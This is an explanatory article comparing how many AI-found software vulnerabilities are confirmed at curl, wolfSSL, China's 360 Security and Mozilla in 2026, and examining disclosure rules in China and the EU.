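The security firms that review findings for Anthropic accept about 94% of them. Maintainers apply their own rules, and their confirmation rates vary far more. In November 2026, the curl project confirmed 11% of the vulnerabilities claimed in one batch from Anthropic. A month earlier, wolfSSL had reported confirming about 97% of findings. The two projects have close ties, since wolfSSL made it possible for curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, to work on curl full-time.

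### From invalid reports to too many valid ones

In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four security reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). One of seven experienced maintainers usually replied within an hour. The team then took from a few hours to several days to decide whether the report described a vulnerability. About 5% of that year's reports did, which at three or four reports a week is roughly one vulnerability every five to seven weeks.

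Language models had written many of the invalid reports and made up some of the problems. The project paid for valid reports at the time, so anyone with a chatbot could submit guesses with almost no effort in the hope of a reward. curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026, and its disclosure policy now rules out rewards.

Stenberg wrote *"ignore the slop"* (October 2026) in reply to readers opposed to AI, who often give him that advice. He writes that slop, meaning worthless machine-made reports, has practically disappeared since the spring. The project had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all made with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate, so ignoring them would leave users with real flaws.

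The end of the bounty may have driven away people who submitted guesses, but the models improved over the same months, so the two effects are hard to separate. The number of reports rose after the payments stopped, so money was evidently not the main reason people sent them. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. It had published only 57 between January 2024, when it became its own CVE Numbering Authority, and June 2026, and some of those 57 are also among the 81.

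### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities become one

Stenberg announced the result of curl's first scan with Claude Mythos Preview in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026). The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and its report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", according to a summary of the post, easytool-me.pages.dev's *Mythos Finds a curl Vulnerability*. No one at curl had confirmed them yet. After hours of review, the project's security team accepted one of the five as a low-severity vulnerability and planned to publish its CVE record with a release in late June.

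Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. Under the project's policy, a problem that arises only when another program breaks the documented rules for using curl's functions is probably not a vulnerability. The last of the five was an ordinary bug.

To illustrate the rule about documentation, suppose the invented picture viewer's caption code is a library for other programs, and its manual tells programmers never to pass it a caption longer than 64 bytes. An agent notices that the code doesn't enforce the limit, and causes a crash with a test program that passes a 5,000-byte caption. The agent has described the code correctly, but the maintainer can reply that the test program ignored the manual, and that any program that passes on unchecked captions is itself flawed. Another maintainer might add the check and issue a CVE number anyway, because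 some programmer will eventually use the library without reading the manual.

The confirmed share is 20% (one of five), but five findings are too few to estimate a rate. The short list was also poor evidence that curl had few flaws left. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no findings. By the next day, the security company Aisle had sent 29 reports from its own AI system, six of which led to CVE records, according to Aisle's Fort (2026) in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

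Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic found a flaw in curl with the company's OSS Scanner. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, ranks it among the worst in curl for a long time. After certain failed uploads, curl kept using memory that it had already released. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and might then run code on the victim's machine. The team rated the flaw high rather than critical because so many conditions had to be right that a crash was the most likely result. The project had published only two flaws rated high since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The team confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

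### The 45 reports of November

At the end of October curl enrolled in OSS Scanner, the service that sends maintainers reports that no person has reviewed. On 5 November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The scanner had rated one medium and 44 low, and listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs.

On 9 November, while the maintainers were still working through the batch, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet decided on nine. KIberblick traces those numbers to a LinkedIn post by Stenberg that it could not view. Nine days later, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) gave the project's verdicts on all 45 reports.

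| Count | Calculation | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November, all published reports | 6 / 34 | 18% |
| 9 November, without the undecided ones | 6 / 25 | 24% |
| 9 November, if curl had accepted all nine undecided ones | 15 / 34 | 44% |
| 18 November, whole batch | 5 / 45 | 11% |

The final share is lower than every estimate based on the interim count. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities fell from six to five even though the team had judged another 20 reports. The team must have reversed at least one early verdict, unless VulnCheck's six included a report from somebody else.

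Of the 40 reports that curl did not accept as vulnerabilities, 36 described real bugs and three described no bug. The remaining report proposed a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real defect. That is close to the 94.2% from Anthropic's reviewing firms, which Anthropic says assess "whether it is a real bug". The two results are consistent if both measure real bugs, although VulnCheck argues that the curl verdicts cast doubt on the 94.2%. The comparison is rough because the firms have concentrated on findings that Claude rated high or critical, and curl's batch contained none. Even so, 91% is a very good result for unchecked reports on code that many others had already searched.

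The scanner was much worse at distinguishing vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Stenberg considers its reports high in quality but says it is "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". In this batch, 80% of the reported vulnerabilities turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl earlier in 2026.

Part of that difference comes from curl, which has been gradually raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now treats more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. The same 45 reports might have produced more than five CVE records in the spring, so the 11% depends on curl's requirements as well as on the scanner.

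### Where curl draws the line

A threat model sets out which attacks a project tries to prevent and which precautions it expects users to take themselves. curl's disclosure policy contains much of the project's threat model in the form of a long list of problems that it usually does not treat as vulnerabilities. These are some of them:

| Problem | curl's reasoning |
|---|---|
| A malicious server can crash curl but do nothing worse | Such a server can already cause trouble by stalling, and programs should be able to cope with a crash |
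| curl gradually uses up a little more memory | Programs that run for a long time already need to handle this |
| A transfer never ends | Transfers also stall for harmless reasons |
| The attacker must already have access to the victim's computer or local network | Someone with that access can probably do worse things without curl |
| The flaw exists only in code that curl has not yet released | The project considers only its releases secure |

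Most of these rules have exceptions. For example, a large memory leak can count as a vulnerability because an attacker might use it to shut down a service.

The first rule in the table matters a lot for AI findings because agents and reviewers often use crashes as proof. A firm that reproduces a crash with AddressSanitizer has shown that the defect exists. It may reasonably call the defect a vulnerability, since an outsider who can crash a program at will can make it unavailable. curl's maintainers may accept the demonstration but reject the report, because they expect programs that use curl to survive a crash. The firm and the maintainers can both do their work properly and still disagree about who is responsible for the consequences.

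This kind of disagreement is older than AI-written reports. In 2021, contributors to a curl mailing list discussed a leak that might exhaust a busy program's memory after many months. One objected that by such reasoning "all bugs would be security related". Another proposed counting a leak as a security issue only if a malicious user could knowingly trigger it and cause a failure within a reasonable time.

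Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026) describes a harder case. A website's certificate can cover a whole family of addresses, such as everything ending in ".example.com". curl wrongly accepted such a certificate for the address ".example.com" itself. The team fixed the mistake in December 2025 and added tests for it, but declined to issue a CVE number. Stenberg calls such problems "lower than LOW". The internet's normal address system does not allow a name that starts with a dot, so an attacker would usually have to be on the victim's machine already to make the name work. The attacker would also need control of a server with a matching certificate.

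The reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked curl in February, May and June 2026 to explain its decision, then agreed with the project. In the 2023 dispute over curl's retry delay, MITRE had kept a CVE record that the maintainers wanted removed. curl is now a numbering authority, so it makes the first decision, although reporters can still appeal.

The critical wolfSSL flaw CVE-2026-5194 was also a faulty certificate check, but it put ordinary websites at risk. To rate either mistake, a reviewer has to know what an attacker must control before the faulty check does harm, and much of that information is outside the code.

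Another reason Stenberg refuses CVE numbers in marginal cases is that they create needless work. curl runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, and every new record makes security teams around the world check and update their systems, even if nobody will ever encounter the flaw. But Stenberg also acknowledges that the project does not know how people use curl, so a strict rule could leave someone with an unusual setup without a warning. An overworked team also has an interest in accepting fewer reports as vulnerabilities. Outsiders can at least check whether this affects decisions, since curl now discusses minor reports in public.

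### Why wolfSSL's rate is so much higher

wolfSSL had a good experience with Mythos from the start. In wolfSSL's *How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL*, the company credits Anthropic's findings with eight CVE records and a new release. It was already spending thousands of dollars a month on tests with Claude Opus and other models, and none of them had found what Mythos did. The post does not give the number of reports that Anthropic sent, so the eight records cannot be turned into a confirmation rate.

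Which curl figure to compare with the 97% from October depends on what wolfSSL counts as confirmed. If wolfSSL counts every real defect, the comparable figure for curl's November batch is 91%, and most of the gap disappears. If it counts only vulnerabilities, the comparable figure is 11%, and something else must explain the difference.

Code size probably isn't the explanation. wolfSSL has about 2 million lines, eleven times as many as Mythos scanned in curl, so it has room for more flaws. That would increase the number of findings, but there is no obvious reason why it would make a larger share of them correct. The first findings led to about four CVE records per million lines in wolfSSL (8 / 2) and between five and six in curl (1 / 0.178), though these counts are too small to show that curl had more flaws for its size.

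The purpose of the code better explains the difference. wolfSSL is an encryption library, which exists to keep data secret and verify who is at the other end of a connection, so a mistake in it is more likely to break a security guarantee. curl supports more than two dozen protocols and many combinations of options. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that AI models keep finding sequences of options that cause something unexpected but that nobody is likely to use. These findings are often real bugs, and would lower curl's rate without affecting wolfSSL's.

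Earlier audits may also have contributed to curl's low rate. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, published on 14 October 2026, Stenberg credits Aisle with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other finder. The audit was curl's fifth by outsiders. curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities the same day, and the OSS Scanner reports arrived three weeks later. By then, other people had removed many of the flaws that were easiest to recognise as vulnerabilities, and a larger share of what remained was probably marginal. However, wolfSSL also uses fuzzing, static analysis, outside reviewers and its own AI tools, so heavy testing does not necessarily produce a low rate.

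Finally, the reports may have been selected differently. The 45 curl reports came straight from the scanner, which rated nearly all of them minor. Anthropic's security team had triaged the critical wolfSSL flaw before reporting it. If the findings behind the 97% were also more severe or had passed a human check, wolfSSL would have had fewer reports to reject.

The definition of "confirmed" is probably the most important of these factors. Changing it can raise the share of reports counted as confirmed from 11% to 91% for the same batch of curl reports.

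### The work that a report causes

A maintainer first reads the report. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, even when the problem is simple. curl's policy asks people to explain issues briefly in their own words. The maintainer then runs the proof of concept, which has become easier because the reports usually include a good one. Next, maintainers decide whether the bug is a vulnerability, which may take several people.

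Someone then has to write a patch and a test to make sure the bug does not return. Many of the November reports came with patches. A few of these were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. If the bug is a vulnerability, the team also finds out which versions contain it and when it first appeared, requests a CVE number, and writes an advisory that describes its effects and credits the people involved. For serious flaws, the team keeps the fix private until shortly before the release and warns Linux distributions up to a week ahead.

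In November, 45 reports arrived in one email. At the 2025 pace, that many would have taken about three months to arrive. Stenberg spread them over several days to soften the impact on the team. If two maintainers each spend three hours assessing a report, 45 reports take 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks for one person, before anyone writes a patch. The three hours are an assumption, but curl's own estimate for 2025 ranged from hours to days.

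Better reports can therefore mean more work for maintainers. They can close an invented report once they find the error, but a real bug also needs a fix. In 2025, curl assessed about 20 reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. In the November batch, it assessed only nine per vulnerability, but about seven of those nine described ordinary bugs that also needed fixing. On 18 November, 11 of the reported bugs were still open. The fixes improve curl, although Stenberg points out that AI systems tend to find problems no user has run into.

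wolfSSL puts its average time from report to fix at 36 hours. A fix in the source code may still have to wait for a release: users got the repair for CVE-2026-5194 after 13 days. wolfSSL is also a company that sells its software, whereas curl is a loose group of maintainers with no legal entity behind it, and it relies on sponsors, donations and support contracts that some of them sell.

In October Stenberg described curl's key maintainers as "strained, overloaded". The project considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but decided against it because reporters could appeal and someone else could then issue the CVE numbers. curl joined OSS Scanner voluntarily, and Stenberg writes that it may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

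## China's 360: ten thousand claimed flaws and 212 confirmed

curl explains in public why it accepts or rejects a report. 360 Security Technology, one of China's largest security companies, supports its claims by saying that authorities have confirmed some of its findings. In September 2026 it put the total for its AI system Tulongfeng at more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, 212 of them "authoritatively verified". Nearly all the published figures come from the company itself.

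Researchers at 360, which became known for antivirus software, were finding serious flaws long before language models could. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* credits Chinese researchers with 27% of all vulnerabilities reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android between 2017 and 2023. Until 2020, most of the Chinese reports came from teams associated with 360. It would therefore not be surprising if many of the 10,000 claimed flaws were real, but this record doesn't show how many are.

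### How Tulongfeng searches

360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented Tulongfeng on 24 June 2026 as "China's version of Mythos". According to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters story, he estimated that Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind in basic capability. To compensate, 360 surrounded the model with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. Li (2026), in *让Agent挖漏洞*, reports Zhou's estimate that this support can make a model worth 80 marks perform like one worth 90, though the marks are an illustration and not a test result.

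According to CBINews' *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), the agents begin by working out who might attack a program and where outside data enters it (threat modelling), and they choose the parts most at risk.

Next, they follow the data between source files. The invented picture viewer might read the caption's length in one file, store it in a second and use it in a third to copy the caption. Each file could look harmless on its own, so an agent that read only one might miss the flaw.

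The system then builds an isolated test environment, writes a proof of concept and runs it there. Afterwards the agents review their own performance, which is supposed to improve later searches. Gu (2026), in *国家信息安全漏洞库发布新一期名单*, adds that the system analyses third-party components and can locate some valuable flaws within minutes.

Zhou compares the American approach to training a genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team. The contrast is overdrawn, since Anthropic also runs hundreds of agents on a project. The clearer difference is that 360 gives its agents specialised roles, while Anthropic gives all of its agents much the same general instruction. It is unclear how 360's agents trace data through Windows and Office, because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of either. The agents may work from the compiled programs, which is usually harder.

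Li writes that the tests make every finding "confirmed" rather than "suspected" but produce a smaller total than a blanket search would. But 360's own system runs these tests, which have the same limits as XBOW's automatic validators, so the findings remain candidates until someone outside 360 checks them.

The best-defined result for Tulongfeng comes from the public test CyberGym. Caijing's *刷新世界纪录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026), which the site labels as company publicity, gives success rates of 99.27%, 99.47% and 99.40% in three runs, or 11, 8 and 9 failures in 1,507 tasks. The article describes *reproducing* vulnerabilities, although its headline calls the figure a success rate for *finding* them. CyberGym's main task gives the system a description of each flaw in advance, so the result is weak evidence of Tulongfeng's recall or precision.

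According to the same article, Tulongfeng was the first product to pass the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's assessment of vulnerability-finding agents. The article doesn't include a score, so readers can't calculate Tulongfeng's precision or recall from the result.

### The counts from April to November 2026

SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* covered 360's first large total in April, before the company had launched Tulongfeng under that name. 360 claimed close to 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than 50 of them high-severity. It also said that its agents had "contributed to" about half of the flaws it identified at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest that it won, which could still mean that people did much of the work. Eugenio Benincasa, an ETH Zurich researcher who analysed the claims, thought the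 system was closer to Google's Big Sleep than to Mythos, because it sped up separate stages of the research rather than doing all of it alone.

Caijing's site published the June total in *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026) and the September total in *网络空间安全（天津）论坛，周鸿祎亮出360"倚天屠龙"最新实战数据* (2026). It labels both articles as company publicity. Reuters could not verify the June figures. The latest total comes from Xu's *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理* (2026).

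| Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities claimed | Confirmations claimed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Nearly 1,000 | No figure |
| 24 June | 3,432 | 105 "confirmed by regulators" |
| 2 September | More than 10,000 | 212 "authoritatively verified" |
| 30 October | More than 15,000 | No figure |
| 4 November | More than 15,000 | No figure |

According to the September statement, Tulongfeng had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities "since its release in June". This could mean 10,000 new ones on top of the 3,432, or 10,000 altogether. If they were all new, the system found about 143 a day over the summer and then slowed to roughly 27 a day before the October announcement. If 10,000 was the overall total, it found about 94 a day and then 86. The overall total is probably the right reading because it gives a much steadier pace, although both totals are rounded.

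The number of confirmed flaws doubled between June and September, while the number claimed roughly tripled. The newer findings may have been of lower quality, or the authorities may have confirmed flaws more slowly than the agents found them. The October and November announcements added another 5,000 claimed flaws but did not update the number confirmed.

### Why 105 of 3,432 is not a 3% validity rate

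The 3.1% obtained by dividing 105 by 3,432 isn't comparable to the 94.2% from Anthropic's reviewing firms. Anthropic's rate is a share of the candidates that the firms examined, but 360 has not said how many of the 3,432 findings it submitted to the authorities, or how many the authorities had judged by June.

| If the authorities had judged | Share confirmed |
|---|---|
| 105 findings | 105 / 105 = 100% |
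| 150 findings | 105 / 150 = 70% |
| 1,000 findings | 105 / 1,000 = 10.5% |
| All 3,432 findings | 105 / 3,432 = 3.1% |

The 3.1% is therefore the lowest possible rate. It would be the actual rate only if the authorities had examined every finding and rejected 3,327 of them, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they did. Some findings may also have gone only to the software's makers.

Reports also differ on what the authorities confirmed. According to CBINews, they confirmed the 105 "as high-risk vulnerabilities". If so, the 105 should be compared only with the high-risk findings. In April, about 5% of the claimed flaws were high-severity. The same share of 3,432 would be about 170, so the authorities would have confirmed roughly 60% of the high-risk flaws.

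The company's own release makes that reading doubtful. It says that regulators had confirmed 105 flaws and that the national vulnerability database had classed "several" flaws as high-risk. Securities Times' *三六零发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋* has the same wording. "Several" would be an odd word for all 105. CBINews probably merged the two statements, so the 105 may include flaws of any severity.

The September figure is even harder to interpret because the release doesn't identify who verified the 212 flaws. The verifications could come from Chinese regulators, as in June, or include acknowledgements from companies such as Microsoft. If the definition changed, subtracting 105 from 212 doesn't give the number of new official confirmations.

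### The Office flaw and the Windows flaw

Two of 360's claims concern flaws with CVE numbers, so outsiders can check parts of them. The first concerns CVE-2026-32190, a flaw in Microsoft Office. 360 says the flaw had gone unnoticed for about eight years and that its agent found it within minutes.

The flaw is real. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-32190* (2026) shows that Microsoft published it on 14 April 2026 and rated it critical. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32190* gives it a CVSS score of 8.4, which is high rather than critical, because Microsoft's scale and CVSS use different criteria. Office could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, and an attacker could exploit this to run code on the victim's computer. Data added by the US agency CISA lists no known exploitation.

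None of this shows that an AI agent found the flaw, how long the search took, or how much people helped, because a CVE record describes the flaw and not the search. Zhou says Microsoft officially recognised this finding, along with a five-year-old Windows flaw and a ten-year-old Excel flaw. That recognition would be good evidence that 360 reported them, but Microsoft couldn't confirm how many minutes the search took unless it had observed the search.

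360 also claimed to have found CVE-2026-24293, a flaw in the Windows kernel, the central part of the operating system. This second claim is weaker, because Microsoft credits the discovery to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea, according to SecurityWeek. 360's agent may have found the same flaw independently but too late to receive credit, or the claim may be wrong. The flaw belongs in a count of what the agent can find only if the first explanation is true. In either case, it doesn't add to the number of flaws that Microsoft learned about from 360.

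Other claims are too general to check in this way. Li lists four flaws in core components of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, and 23 in its wider "ecosystem". Those 23 may be in add-ons by other developers, so the combined total doesn't measure the security of OpenClaw itself.

### 3,432 against "6,000"

Antipov (2026), in *Qihoo 360*, compares the June total with Anthropic's under the line "3432 vulnerabilities against 6000". The article attributes the 6,000 to the technology companies with access to Mythos, but the number matches the 6,202 candidates that Claude rated high or critical in Anthropic's own search of open-source projects. Anthropic's partners had a separate total of more than 10,000.

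Anthropic's 6,202 excludes flaws that Claude considered less serious, whereas 360's 3,432 seems to cover all severities. Anthropic's total for all severities at the time was 23,019. Comparing 3,432 with that total would still be unfair to 360, because Anthropic counts every suspected flaw, while 360 says it counts only those that passed a test. The searches also covered different software. Anthropic's figure is for open-source projects, while 360's includes Windows and Office.

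The confirmed numbers aren't comparable either. By May, outside reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of Anthropic's findings as real and serious, about ten times 360's 105. Anthropic chose and paid those reviewers to work through a queue of findings, while a Chinese authority checks what 360 decides to send. The difference may depend more on how many findings each company submitted for checking than on how many real flaws its system found.

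### China's databases and the rules of 2021

When 360 cites "regulators" or "the national vulnerability database", it could mean one of several bodies. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center runs the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD). CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, runs the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs a third platform, where software and hardware makers must report flaws in their products.

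The release says that a database classed "several" flaws as high-risk, and its term for that database most resembles the name of the CNNVD. Gu reports that 360 is one of 11 companies in the CNNVD's top group of technical partners, which help to find, analyse and deal with vulnerabilities. Gu also says 360 regularly supplies the database with original findings. The database's staff are therefore judging a partner's work when they assess 360's reports, though they may still judge it strictly.

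An entry in one of these databases doesn't always mean its staff confirmed the flaw themselves. For the Office flaw, Vulners lists an entry in the CNNVD on 14 April, the day Microsoft published the flaw, and one in the CNVD a week later. Staff could have based both entries on Microsoft's announcement. The flaw has a CVE number and separate entries in two Chinese databases and a European one, so adding the databases' totals together would count it four times.

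The rules on reporting are in the *Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, which the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued in July 2021. They took effect that September. "Network products" include software and hardware.

Article 7 puts the main duty on the makers of these products. Once a maker finds or learns of a vulnerability in its product, it must assess the flaw immediately and report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. It must also arrange a fix promptly and tell affected users how to protect themselves. The platform passes reports to CNCERT and to a notification centre under the police ministry.

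Article 6 encourages outside finders to inform the maker, and Article 10 encourages them to report to the state's platforms, including the CNNVD, but neither article requires it. Article 9 bars them from publishing a flaw before the maker has provided a fix, unless they have assessed the need for early publication with the maker and reported to the industry and police ministries. It also bars them from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker.

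If 360 finds a flaw in its own antivirus software, it must tell the ministry within two days. If it finds one in someone else's program, the rules only encourage it to tell the ministry. But once 360 tells a maker covered by the rules, that maker must report the flaw within two days, so the ministry can still learn of it before a fix exists. It is less clear how strictly the ministry applies this requirement to foreign companies selling software in China.

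SecurityWeek writes that Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly. *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*, a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal, goes further and says researchers must disclose any flaw they find to security agencies. Neither description clearly distinguishes software makers from the people who find flaws.

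In practice, though, a company that values its standing with the authorities has good reason to report a flaw even where the rules only encourage it to. In late 2021 Alibaba Cloud discovered a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source component that it had not made, and told the maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation. That December, the *21st Century Business Herald* reported that the industry ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership on sharing threat information because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

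The restriction on sharing details abroad also limits how 360 can prove its claims. It could not legally give its unfixed findings to a foreign security firm for review, the way Anthropic does with the six firms it has hired. The rules would not obviously prevent a ledger of hashes, because it would reveal no technical details.

### What American and European bodies confirm

American and European databases can't supply the missing confirmation, because they serve other purposes. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds information such as severity scores, weakness types and affected products to published CVE records. Its analysts normally work from public documents and don't reproduce the flaw.

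CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear action that users can take, such as installing an update. The Office flaw could be genuine and severe and still not meet these criteria.

The EU's vulnerability database listed the Office flaw 92 minutes after its CVE record appeared, according to timestamps on Vulners, so the entry probably came from an automatic import rather than a separate investigation.

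Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report certain flaws. The act applies to most software and connected devices on the EU market, including those sold before that date. The reporting duty is much narrower than China's in one respect, but its first deadline is shorter.

| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
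| Who must report | Makers of network products | Manufacturers of software and connected devices |
| Which flaws | Any vulnerability in the product | Vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting |
| Deadline | 2 days | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| Recipient | The industry ministry | A national response team and the EU agency ENISA |
| Outside finders | The rules encourage them to report | They may report voluntarily |

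The manufacturer must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protection becomes available. Suppose 360 finds the caption flaw in the picture viewer and tells its European manufacturer. The manufacturer has to report the flaw to the EU only if it learns of reliable evidence that someone is using the flaw in an attack, and the 24 hours begin when it learns this. A report under the act is therefore evidence that a flaw is already causing harm, but it comes from the manufacturer, and ENISA, which receives it, may not have tested the flaw.

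### The argument over telling governments early

A state that receives details of an unfixed flaw can warn its own institutions, but its intelligence services could also use the flaw to break into other people's systems. Benincasa fears that better discovery will lead to offensive use more directly in China than in democratic countries, because Chinese companies have close ties to the state. Georgetown researcher Dakota Cary, cited by Antipov via Forbes, is particularly worried about the CNNVD because the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, controls it. Cary's earlier research found that 360 had supplied the CNNVD with at least 35 vulnerabilities a year. Cary is also concerned that the database delays publishing some flaws.

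These concerns apply whether or not finders have a legal duty to report flaws. Li says 360 has reported 250,000 vulnerabilities to regulators over the years. The number is so large that it may include flaws in individual websites or reports that 360 collected from other people, and Li doesn't say how many came from Tulongfeng. But it shows that the company routinely reports flaws to the state. The 105 confirmations that 360 offers as proof of quality also imply that state bodies received those findings, so 360 has shared at least that many flaws with the authorities, though some makers may have released fixes first.

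Evidence that China's spies have used flaws reported under the rules is mostly circumstantial. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* found that China-based attackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and judged that this probably reflected the first full year of the new requirements. The timing is consistent with this, but attackers could also have found or bought more flaws themselves.

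The case for early reporting also rests on a government's ability to act on the information. It can tell hospitals or power companies to switch off a vulnerable function before a patch is ready, and press a slow manufacturer to produce one. China's rules also forbid people to sell vulnerabilities illegally or to publish tools made for exploiting them. Zhou argues that China must find and fix its own flaws first, because American organisations could use Mythos to search Chinese systems while Chinese companies have no access to it.

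In the speech Sina published as *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), Zhou says that this ability serves both defence and attack, and that Western powers have long collected and bought vulnerabilities as strategic assets. Hoarding by other governments is a reason to want flaws fixed quickly, but it does little to reassure the users of a foreign product whose unfixed flaws reach a Chinese ministry.

The European rule has drawn similar objections. In an open letter of October 2023, dozens of security specialists warned that 24-hour reporting would give government agencies a store of unpatched flaws, which spies might misuse and hackers might steal. They asked the EU to forbid using these reports for intelligence or offensive purposes. The final act lets a national team delay sharing a report with its counterparts in exceptional cases, for security reasons. The risk is also smaller than under a rule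 that covers every flaw, because manufacturers must report only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, and the product's other users need a warning. When only the finder and manufacturer know about a flaw, telling a government within two days is less useful for protecting users, and an intelligence service would gain far more from the report.

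## Mozilla and Microsoft: companies searching their own code

Microsoft has to agree that a Windows flaw reported by 360 exists before anyone fixes it, but no outsider has to agree when Microsoft finds the flaw itself.

A company has practical advantages when it searches its own code. Its agents can use its real build system and its developers' tests, and the engineers who check the findings already know the code. It can also compare each finding with its private list of known bugs, which outside finders such as XBOW can't see.

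Companies also repair flaws in their own code faster. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks to 22 May 2026, according to Anthropic. By the same date, maintainers had patched 97 flaws from Anthropic's open-source programme, which had been running for months. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The evidence for the two counts also differs, because maintainers outside Anthropic decided that the 97 flaws needed fixing, whereas the 2,100 could include false alarms that customers patched without anyone noticing the mistake.

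### How Mozilla searched Firefox

Mozilla had tried older language models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on Firefox's code. Those models only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms for large-scale use. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement since then to agents that can write and run test cases. After fixing a first set of flaws that Anthropic sent in February 2026, Mozilla built its own agent system on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure.

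Each agent works on a temporary virtual machine. As in Anthropic's search, it concentrates on one file and tries to write a test case to prove any bug it finds. The findings then go straight into Mozilla's normal process for security bugs. Mozilla removes those it already knows about, and engineers rate the rest, fix them and test the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

One of the bugs was in how Firefox lays out tables. Firefox stored a row count in a field that could only hold numbers up to 65,535, and a special setting let a page with more rows bypass the limit check. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years, even though the test case was extremely small.

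Many of the other findings were sandbox escapes. Firefox displays websites in restricted processes called sandboxes, so an attacker who takes over one of them still has to break into the main program. An agent searching for a way to do this is allowed to rewrite parts of Firefox to imitate a sandbox that an attacker already controls, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. A bug found this way is real, but to use it, an attacker would need a second bug to take over the sandbox first.

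### 271 bugs in three CVE records

On 21 April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff into collective CVE records, so the release did not produce 271 new records. Firefox 150 had three of these collective records.

| CVE record | Bugs in it |
|---|---|
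| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 |
| Total | 316 |

The total is 45 higher than 271 because Mozilla's records also include bugs it found by fuzzing, by hand and with other AI models.

A flaw reported by an outside finder normally gets its own CVE record. Anthropic's researchers had reported three flaws to Mozilla a couple of months earlier, and each has a separate record that credits them. A search for records crediting Anthropic could therefore find those three and miss the 271. Some other browser makers issue no CVE records for flaws they find themselves. The same 316 bugs could produce no records, three records or 316, depending on the vendor's practice. Applied strictly, the CVE Program's rule that independently fixable problems count separately would give a number much closer to 316.

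Two people might also count differently because of severity. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low, so someone who counts only serious flaws would report 180. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to do something unusual and complicated. Low-rated bugs include crashes that cause no real harm, which curl would often treat as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

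Mozilla rates a bug high when AddressSanitizer reports a dangerous type of memory error, and it generally doesn't test whether an attacker could exploit the bug. This leaves more time for repairs and avoids dismissing a flaw that later turns out to be exploitable. It also means that some of the 180 high-rated bugs may be useless to attackers. Most of the others would have to be combined with further flaws to break into Firefox.

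Mozilla usually keeps its bug reports secret for several months after a fix. This time it made 12 public early to support its claims. They describe serious and varied bugs, including one about 15 years old and another about 20. But Mozilla chose which reports to release, and 12 are too few to verify the total of 271.

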